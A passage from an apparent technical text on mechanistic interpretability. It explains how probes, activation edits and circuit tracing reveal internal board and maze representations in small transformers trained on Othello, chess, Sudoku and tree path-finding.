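The experimenter repeats this for the other squares and for every layer. A nonlinear probe replaces W with a small MLP, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

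Probe accuracy is evidence of learning only insofar as it is higher for the trained network than for an untrained one. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) fitted linear probes to a chess network and to an untrained copy with random parameters. The probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 per cent of the time in the trained network and 74.7 per cent of the time in the untrained one. Accuracy is this high in the untrained network because random parameters still preserve some information about the moves and because many squares are easy to guess.

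Another control is to fit the same probe to the raw input. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) did this for several versions of Othello in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. In one version, discs never change colour and every game fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern. A linear probe can recover that board perfectly from the list of moves alone, so a perfect score on the trained network isn't evidence that the network computes the board.

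Experimenters can also shuffle the labels, so that each set of activations is paired with the board from some other game. The probe's accuracy on new games should then fall to what it could get by guessing each square's usual contents. If accuracy stays higher, the procedure has a fault, such as the same games appearing in both the fitting and test data.

The probe's power also needs a limit, because a probe can itself learn the structure it is supposed to find, as Brodjian and colleagues note, citing work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Brodjian and colleagues' second test world, Rayworld, contains two moving discs that the network sees only as a row of pixels. MLP probes read the discs' positions and velocities almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, in every version except one where discs temporarily vanish. In the other versions, the probe could evidently do most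 of the computation needed to find the positions and velocities itself.

### Editing a state

An edit tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. An experimenter can flip the disc on C4 from black to white as follows.

1. Work out which moves would be legal if C4 were white, and keep the case only if they differ from the moves that are legal now.
2. Take a direction w from the probe, such as the row of W that scores "white" on C4.
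3. Run the network on the original moves, but add the direction to the residual stream at the last move: x′ = x + αw, where α sets the strength.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.
5. Repeat the run without an edit, and again with random directions of the same length.

Edits in random directions are a useful control because any large edit changes the output, and under a loose measure that change can pass for success. The Othello studies use a strict measure: if N moves are legal on the edited board, they take the network's N most probable moves and count both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Their main comparison is with no edit, but the strict measure makes this less of a weakness, since a random edit would rarely produce exactly the right set of moves.

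### Othello-GPT

A legal move in Othello traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can affect distant squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained a "synthetic" version on 20 million games of random legal moves and a "championship" version on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic network and 5.17 per cent for the championship one, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Vafa and colleagues later tested both trained networks with detours.

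To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with a disc on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games it could not have seen.

They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, compared with 26.7 per cent in an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the synthetic network. Their error in the untrained network never fell below 25 per cent, so the probe's extra power could not explain the result. In the championship network, their lowest error was 9.4 per cent.

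To edit the board state, Li and colleagues calculated how the activations would have to change for the nonlinear probe to decode a different board, then moved them in that direction in small steps. Changing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one example they traced, the flipped disc had reverted by the next layer. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end.

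Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94 per cent of the edits must have produced exactly the right moves. A second set of 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for them from its training games. It averaged 0.06 errors on those boards.

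#### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board had no simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe on the same network from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

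The lower figure is roughly what a probe would score if it identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average over a game, and correct guesses on half of the remaining 47 per cent bring the total to about 76 per cent.

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("theirs"), and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour even from activations that contain both numbers exactly. An MLP can compute the product, which would explain why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

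The choice between "mine" and "black" matters, though it seems trivial to a person looking at a board, because the network predicts moves for both players under the same rules and never needs the colours as such. A failed probe therefore shows only that a quantity is not there in the form the analyst looked for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst who probes for distance will call the representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

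The new labels also make the board easier to read from the moves themselves. Brodjian and colleagues found that a linear probe on the raw moves eliminates 79 per cent of the errors that come from always guessing each square's most common contents. A linear probe on the activations of their own trained Othello network eliminates 97.5 per cent. The probe on the trained network therefore makes about an eighth as many errors as the probe on the raw moves, a substantial gain but a much smaller one than a comparison with chance would suggest.

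Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing by adding a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer instead of making repeated small steps. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to other network designs and training setups, and the main finding held.

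#### What decoding and editing establish

With the controls in place, a successful probe shows that the board is easier to decode from the network's activations than from the moves. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the altered activations much as they would to a different board.

Neither result shows how the network obtained the board. With the walker, the experimenter had to supply another move after the edit to tell whether the network kept a counter or recounted. In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the activations at the last move and scored only the next prediction. A network would pass this test whether it updates its previous board or works out the board afresh from the whole game. Researchers have to trace the computation to find out which it does, and the next section covers that work.

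### Boards that can be read but not changed

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited an eight-layer Othello network one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves as intended, but edits in the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes read the board there with 99.5 per cent accuracy, at or near their best. A one-layer network also contained a linearly readable board, but editing it did not change the network's moves. A four-layer network behaved much like the eight-layer one.

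The likely reason is that the board is useful only if enough of the network remains to turn it into moves. By the last two layers the network has probably already used it, and in a one-layer network little computation follows the edit. An edit can therefore fail in a late layer even if the network relies heavily on the board in earlier ones. Brodjian and colleagues found the same pattern in their Othello network, where edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards.

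They then tested how far editing depends on the rules of the game by training the same eight-layer design on four versions of Othello. The versions differed in two rules. Players either had to trap opposing discs, as usual, or could play on any square next to one of their own, and trapped discs either changed colour or did not.

In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing each square's most common contents. The edit score covers only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. It is +1 if the predictions match the edited board and −1 if they still match the original. The last column uses an *inverse map*, a small network trained to produce activations from a board. Its output replaces the whole residual stream at one layer.

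| Version of Othello | Probe on raw moves | Probe on network | Edit with linear probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Play next to own disc, discs flip | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Play next to own disc, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Versions with higher probe scores mostly have lower edit scores. In the last version, each square always receives the same colour, so the network can predict perfectly without representing colour separately from the square. The training games contain no information about what would follow if a disc had the other colour.

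The version in the third row is more puzzling, because its legal moves still depend on the colours. When the researchers fitted the inverse map to a single stage of the game instead of all stages at once, its edit score rose from −0.03 to +0.86. So an edit could set the board in this network, but the general-purpose edits didn't. A failed edit shows that one particular edit doesn't control the output, but it is weak evidence that the network ignores the state.

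Successful edits also need cautious interpretation. In Rayworld, the experimenter can control the network by specifying the discs' positions, even though the network may never represent positions as such. Pushing the activations along the probe's directions did not move a disc in the predicted frame, but editing them with an inverse map from the discs' positions and velocities to activations did. Brodjian and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into an image and found a rough version of the next frame at about the layer where the inverse map starts to work. They infer that the map succeeds by writing part of that picture.

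Their explanation is that ordinary prediction in Rayworld never requires the network to compute where the discs are. They tested this by rendering each frame from a different viewpoint, which the network received only after its internal state was fixed. In a version with eight pixels per frame, the score for edits with a linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

### Is the board one thing or 192?

A linear probe for Othello consists of 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. This leaves open how the network organises them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square s and one vector f for each possible content c. A linear map turns the activations into a matrix B, and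 the score for content c on square s is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe therefore uses the same vector for "mine" on every square and the same vector for C4 whatever the square contains. It represents each square with 52 numbers and each possible content with two. It reaches 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. To test whether any compression would do as well, Lee and colleagues tried a standard low-rank approximation of the linear probe with about the same number of parameters as theirs, which reached only 85 per cent.

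The vectors for neighbouring squares also resemble each other. The row and column distances between squares account for 54 per cent of the variation in similarity between their vectors. As a control, the researchers replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors that encoded the same boards, and the figure fell to 24 per cent. Part of the map-like arrangement therefore comes from the statistics of the game and the design of the probe.

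Edits with the factored probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but edits with the ordinary linear probe did equally well. The results therefore do not show which probe better describes how the network represents the board, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself builds its board by combining square vectors with content vectors.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used edits to test whether a network shares one code between games. They trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear, so the same moves can produce different boards in different games. Even so, probe directions from standard Othello worked nearly as well for editing either variant's board as the variant's own directions. The network seems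 to use much the same code for both boards.

They also compared the probe directions. For standard Othello and the variant where discs disappear, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.67. After a rotation that matched the two sets as closely as possible, it exceeded 0.90 at most layers. The rotation alone accounts for much of this similarity, because sets of shuffled probe weights reached 0.68 after the same treatment, so 0.90 should be compared with 0.68 rather than zero.

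The strongest case was a version of Othello with the usual rules but scrambled names for the squares. The similarity rose from 0.03 before the rotation, no better than chance, to 0.98 after it. Chawla and colleagues then applied a single rotation to the network's activations during a standard game. At every layer but the last, this made the network predict the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary.

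A network trained on two games must also infer which game's rules apply. Early in a game, the moves are often legal under both sets of rules. The researchers identified a few components in the fourth and fifth layers that carry this information, and pushed their outputs towards one game or the other. Without an edit, 48 per cent of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in standard Othello. This share rose to 68 per cent after a push towards standard Othello and fell to 1 per cent after a push towards the variant.

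For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure on another part of the fifth layer, using the direction that best distinguished the games there. The share stayed at its starting level. This control is more demanding than a random direction because they chose it for its relation to the same question.

### Chess: deleting a piece

Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the Othello network trained on championship games. It was therefore unclear whether networks develop an editable board only when trained on huge sets of artificial games. Karvonen trained networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many games as in the championship set. The networks read the written record of each game one character at a time. A 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

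The linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece, each labelled "mine" or "theirs", for 13 classes in total. They reached the 99.6 per cent accuracy mentioned above.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe direction for that piece on its square, leaving the game record unchanged. The network's moves were then checked against a board without that piece. Only about 41 per cent were legal without the edit, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92 per cent were legal.

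The edit did more than discourage the network from moving the erased piece. The edited network's moves were legal on the original board only 85.4 per cent of the time, so at least 6.6 per cent of its moves were legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto the vacated square. In those cases the network treated the square as empty.

The edit was less clean than in Othello. One move in 12 was still illegal, and deleting one pawn made the positions of the others less distinct in heat maps of the probe's output. The probe directions for different squares may overlap, so that subtracting one disturbs its neighbours.

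Karvonen also looked for the strength of the players, which the board does not show. A linear probe told low-rated from high-rated players with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent in an untrained network. He then added or subtracted a "skill" direction while the 16-layer network played against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
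|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

From the normal starting position, the edit works well only for making the network play worse. The fall to 11.9 per cent is less informative than the rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent because many kinds of damage would weaken a network's play, though Karvonen kept the edit weak enough for more than 98 per cent of moves to remain legal. The rise is much harder to produce by accident. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves may look like beginners' play, so the network predicts more of the same until the edit changes its estimate of the players' skill.

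### Mazes: adding a passage and removing one

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two six-layer transformers that solve mazes on grids of up to seven by seven cells. The input lists the open passages between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after most of them, then gives the start and the target, and the network has to write out the path. Because the input already contains all the passages, finding them in the activations would be little evidence of a world model. Most of the evidence has to come from editing the activations.

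Earlier researchers had tried and failed to edit such networks with linear probes. Spies and colleagues instead used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions. Sparse autoencoders are meant to handle superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. They need no labels, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a vocabulary beforehand. The analyst still has to work out what the directions stand for, which Spies and colleagues did by training simple classifiers to match them to passages in the maze.

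One of the two networks represented each passage with a single direction at the semicolon. The other used two directions, one specific to the passage and one that appeared at semicolons in general. The researchers suspect that this explains the earlier failures, because a linear probe would have blended the two directions, and edits made with it would have disturbed both.

They added a passage by setting its direction to a high value at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its direction to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then wrote the correct path for the altered maze. Adding passages worked more often than removing them. They interpret this as a sign that the network relies more on the presence of a passage than on its absence. Alternatively, the removal may have been incomplete, because the passage still appears in the input and later layers may be able to read it there.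 An added passage needs to be present in only one form.

In the network with two directions per passage, every removal failed because the tests started from mazes that this network could not solve even before the edit. These mazes had an extra passage, which made their descriptions longer than any in training. Adding the same kind of passage by editing the activations worked in 35 per cent of cases, so the network could sometimes use more passages than it had seen in training if the input was not longer too.

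### Detecting illegal moves from the inside

The rules of Othello determine which boards can follow the current one. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether Othello-GPT's activations reveal that a move has broken these rules, as well as the current board. They replaced one move in legal games with an illegal one, which went to an occupied square, trapped none of the opponent's discs, or would have been legal only for the other player.

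The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.94 after the fifth layer. When they also had to name the type of violation, they were right 78 per cent of the time.

Cao and colleagues then built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the distance that the activations travel from one move to the next:

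d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Here z_t is the residual stream at move t. The detector compares each distance with the usual one at that stage of a legal game. It scores a move highly if the steps from that move onwards are unusually short compared with those just before it. Its AUROC was about 0.68 overall, about 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and about 0.60 for moves to occupied squares.

The researchers repeated the measurement on the outputs of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder, each of which represented the 512 activations using 8,192 directions. Several did better than the raw activations, and the best, a gated sparse autoencoder, reached about 0.75. Part of that gain may come from picking the best of eight.

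A detector with these scores would be of little use as an alarm. When run on the raw activations at the threshold with the best balance, it catches about 66 per cent of illegal moves but also flags about 32 per cent of legal ones. The network rarely breaks the rules in its own games (885 out of 1,000 were legal throughout), so almost every alarm would be false. The detector also requires the moves that follow a suspected violation. Cao and colleagues show only a correlation between step length and illegal moves, and leave for later work whether pushing the activations towards a violation would make the network commit one.

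## Tracing the computation from input to output

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so some parts of the network must build that representation and others must use it to make predictions. Circuit analysis tries to identify these parts. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation, such as retrieving an earlier token or combining two facts about the board.

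### A transformer small enough to draw

In a tiny network, a reader can follow the whole computation. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer whose residual stream has two numbers at each position in the sequence, so every internal state is a point on a plane. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number, while any token may appear elsewhere. The network has one layer, with a single attention head and an MLP of 32 neurons, and processes at most eight tokens at a time. Training for 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop reduced its error rate after plus signs from about 90 per cent to nearly zero.

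To follow this network, we need to know how attention sets its weights. At each place i, the head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

weight(i, j) = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

where j runs over the places up to and including i, and d is the length of a key (here 2). The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values determine what arrives.

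For the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the correct next token is 6. The network computes it as follows.

1. It turns each token and its position into a point. The even numbers lie well apart from each other, the odd numbers lie close together, and the plus sign is far from both groups. A token's position shifts its point slightly.
2. The query of the final plus sign has larger dot products with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd ones. Among even numbers, later positions score higher, so the 6 gets most of the weight.
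3. The output of attention is therefore almost a copy of the value vector of the 6.
4. Adding this vector to the residual stream moves the plus sign's point into the region of the plane where the rest of the network predicts 6.

The lower half of the plane contains one such region for each even number. The points for plus signs start in that half, so attention only has to move them to the correct region. The points for numbers end up in the upper half, where the network assigns some probability to many tokens, as it should when anything may follow.

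This account explains nearly all of the network's behaviour on the task. But it treats the MLP as a map from points to predictions and does not explain how the 32 neurons produce that map. Mahajne and Moldwin also analysed only one training run, so another run might arrange the points differently.

### Tools for larger networks

Othello-GPT is far too large to draw. But because each part of a transformer adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum:

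x_final = x₀ + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here x₀ is the vector for the input token, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer ℓ. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's final score, or logit, is the dot product of x_final with that token's vector in the output matrix. Researchers can therefore split the logit into one contribution from each part, a method known as *direct logit attribution*. They can also use the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show what the network would predict if it stopped there.

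Analysts can also inspect single neurons. A neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a function that suppresses negative values, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. They can compare the neuron's activity with the true state of the game, and its output vector with the vectors for the possible moves.

These methods only describe what happens in a normal run. To find out whether a part matters, researchers intervene. *Ablation* replaces a part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. For activation patching, researchers call the input that supplies the activation "clean" and the one that receives it "corrupted". The two have different correct answers. A common measure of the effect is

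restored share = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

where D is the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one. A value of 1 means that the copied activation restored the clean answer completely.

Interventions can give misleading results. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) points out that replacing an activation may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Other parts of the network may also compensate for a removed part, which makes that part look less important than it is.

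### Othello-GPT: from moves to a board

The network computes very early which squares are empty. Each token names a square, and discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet occurred. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current token, as vectors that point almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them.

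Disc colours are harder to track because every move flips discs. A person would take the previous board and turn over the trapped discs. Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this one move at a time in a game of up to 60 moves, so it must combine information from many moves in parallel, like a transformer that tracks the walker.

He et al. traced how a smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, computed that a disc had been flipped. They used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each attention layer and MLP into features, then calculated how much features lower in the network contributed to one higher up, without changing any activations. In their example, White, Black and White had filled three adjacent squares along a diagonal in three consecutive moves, so the last move flipped Black's disc.

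1. Heads in the first layer bring the three moves together at the current place, with information about who made them.
2. The MLP in the second layer combines these features like an AND gate and produces a feature for "the middle disc is now White's".
3. Heads in the third layer add information about nearby squares from earlier places in the sequence. One head appears to read from moves by the same player, and another from moves by the opponent. What was "mine" at the opponent's move becomes "theirs" at the current one.

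This network reuses earlier results, but it takes them from lower layers, where its representation of the board is still incomplete. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) describes a similar process in the full-size network, whose attention layers copy the colours of discs from earlier moves, but calls this account a rough approximation. He et al. likewise present only selected cases and do not claim a general explanation. In step 3, the three largest contributors supplied only a small part of the feature's activation, although most of the others had similar meanings.

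*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruder rule in the full-size network. Neuron 421 in the second layer activates when A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are both occupied. It shifts the network's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, in which case all three belong to the player who has just moved. A first-layer neuron suppresses the rule if B4 is empty.

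The rule does not depend on the colours on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and in those cases the network reaches the correct board only in later layers. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study behind this finding, argues that the rule operates in all games, but only hypothesises that the rest of the board comes from many similar rules. The probe's readings rise and fall repeatedly over the first five layers, as we would expect if the network were adding up many such rules that are usually but not always correct.

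### Othello-GPT: from the board to legal moves

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that respond almost exactly when at least one of the patterns for a particular square is present. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons cover about 75 per cent of all patterns.

Ablating a single neuron in the fourth to seventh layers had only a small effect, lowering the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15 per cent. The neurons there seem to suppress moves that already score highly. This would help the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which is the best strategy for predicting the random games it was trained on.

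*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy on legal moves stayed high when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

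They also tested how the neurons affect individual moves. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and ablated the neurons whose trees responded to the first. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions with only the first pattern and by 3.1 points in positions with only the second. The contrast was clearer outside the central 16 squares, where the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34 per cent of positions with only the first pattern and 8 per cent of those with only the second.

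So the descriptions identify neurons that matter for the stated pattern. But even in the more favourable set of squares, about two-thirds of the moves kept over a tenth of their probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms their trees miss. For instance, a tree with four questions cannot capture a rule with five conditions.

#### Legal moves before the full board

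If the network always computed the complete board before the legal moves, the board should become readable in an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which linear probes decode all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the logit lens gives exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes readable in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

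The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal, so it does not seem to arise just because legal moves do not depend on every square. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may often be enough to predict them. The network still uses its representation of the board, since editing it in the second half of games left only 0.11 errors per position, compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits operate side by side, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later ones use the board to refine it.

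The network's representation of the board also becomes less accurate towards the end of the game. The network may compute the board less precisely because shortcuts suffice, or it may have learned the shortcuts because the board is hard to compute. Its predictions get worse too. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability assigned to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

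#### Can many local rules amount to a world model?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they cannot rule out that it also has a compact algorithm. Maar tested and disproved a different theory of how the MLPs compute which discs to flip, but still takes the results as mild evidence against the heuristics account. No one has yet explained how the network computes the colours of the whole board.

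Even if the heuristics account is right, the network may still have a world model. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a readable state that shapes the output, but the computation of that state can be untidy. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* treats a world model as a form of modularity, in which many early circuits compute one board and many later circuits use it. Edits to the internal board are good evidence for this arrangement. Changing one square can produce the right moves for a board that no game can reach, which would not happen if thousands of separate rules led directly from past moves to the next one.

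Local rules may also be close to the best that a transformer can do. Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post noted that a transformer would have to apply even a general rule to every square separately, in a single pass, so a general rule might save little. One commenter suggested looking for an analogy with *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data switches to a general method after much more training.

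The distinction matters more for predicting failures, because local rules that work on nearly every ordinary board can still give the wrong result on combinations of discs that were rare in training. Lin and colleagues suggest that this could explain the network's rare illegal moves, but they did not examine the errors. The evidence so far favours the view that the network uses approximate rules to build a shared representation of the board, and also uses shortcuts late in the game.

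### Sudoku: a state organised by constraints

Researchers studying Othello networks looked for the contents of each square and found them. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tried the same approach on Sudoku and found a different arrangement. In Sudoku, each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid. Their eight-layer transformer, trained on the steps of a solving program, including its guesses and retractions, solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

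Linear probes at the end of the clues identified the digit in a cell with at most 80 per cent accuracy. In the middle layers, probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. Probes there also perfectly identified the *candidates* of each cell, the digits that its row, column and box still allow.

The directions of the candidate probes suggest how the network stores candidates. For the same digit, the directions for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared one row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared two (such as a row and a box), and about zero if they shared none. These values are close to the 1/3, 2/3 and zero we would get if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for its row, column and box.

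The perfect probes alone are not evidence of a learned world model, because a weighted sum of the input tokens gives the same information, as it does for the walker's position. A weighted sum also gives the digit in each cell, but the network keeps that digit in a less readable form. The network has therefore reorganised its input around the facts that determine legal placements, which is more informative than the probes' accuracy. This may also save space, because the residual stream has 576 dimensions, and there are 729 combinations of a digit with a cell but only 243 of a digit with a row, column or box.

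Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the following procedure for the most common forced step, a *naked single*, in which a cell has only one candidate left.

1. Heads in the middle layers gather the placements from particular rows, columns or boxes.
2. For each digit already present there, they lower the scores of further placements of that digit in the same row, column or box. They raise the scores of missing digits.
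3. By the last MLP, the correct digit has the highest of the nine scores for its cell in 98.8 per cent of naked singles.
4. A neuron in the last MLP detects that the cell has only one candidate and raises all nine scores for that cell by almost the same amount. The correct digit keeps its lead, and the network fills this cell next.

The last step uses 91 neurons, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. To test this step, the researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and ablated the neuron for the one that the network was about to fill. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single rose slightly. This is strong evidence that these neurons select which cell to fill. When the researchers ablated three of the heads, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points in the rows, columns or box that a head covered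 and fell slightly in comparable regions, which supports step 2.

The evidence that the network uses the row, column and box directions is less specific. Overwriting three of them to indicate that a digit was already present changed the top prediction in 99 per cent of cases in the middle layers. But the same edit changed it in at least 95 per cent of cases in the first three layers, where, according to the paper, this representation has not yet formed, so the edit must have had other effects. The traced procedure covers only naked singles. It does not explain how the network finds a digit's only remaining place in a row, column or box, or how it guesses and backtracks when no forced step remains.

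### Searching a tree from the goal upwards

Path-finding requires several steps of reasoning before the network outputs anything. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal and the root, and the network must output the path from the root to the goal. It found the correct path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

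Suppose the path runs from the root, node 3, through nodes 8 and 2 to the goal, node 11. The network works up from the goal, and since each node has only one parent, it doesn't have to try every branch as it would if it started at the root.

1. In the first layer, attention copies the upper node of each edge to the place of its lower node, so the place for 11 also contains 2. It copies the goal to the final place, where the network will make its prediction.
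2. In the second layer, attention at the final place finds the edge that leads to 11 and copies its upper node, 2.
3. The third layer finds the edge that leads to 2 and copies 8. The fourth finds 3, which is the current position.
4. The next node on the path must be the one just below the current position, 8.

The researchers tested this account with *causal scrubbing*, a stricter form of patching. It replaces an activation with one from another input for which the proposed algorithm gives the same value. If the third layer really writes the node two edges above the goal, they should be able to take its output from any other tree with the same node in that place, without making the predictions worse. They measured the result as

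recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the prediction error and L_random is the error of a model that gives every token equal probability. For paths of up to five edges, they recovered close to 100 per cent. This is the most complete test of a proposed algorithm among the larger networks in this section, because it checks the content of each step and not only whether a part matters.

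The network can climb at most five edges because one of its six layers prepares the edges, leaving five to climb. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer uses, such as commas, and joins them to the main path later. A probe read the partial paths from these positions with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed or false edges. Replacing the stored activations had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a substantial effect on longer paths.

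The network also has a fallback that raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of its upper node and lowers the score of its lower node, except for edges that start at the current node, which the network ignores. For most inner nodes, the two effects roughly cancel. A child of the current node gets no reduction, so its score rises if it has any children. This fallback can favor the wrong branch, but it is often right on these trees' long paths, which have fewer branches.

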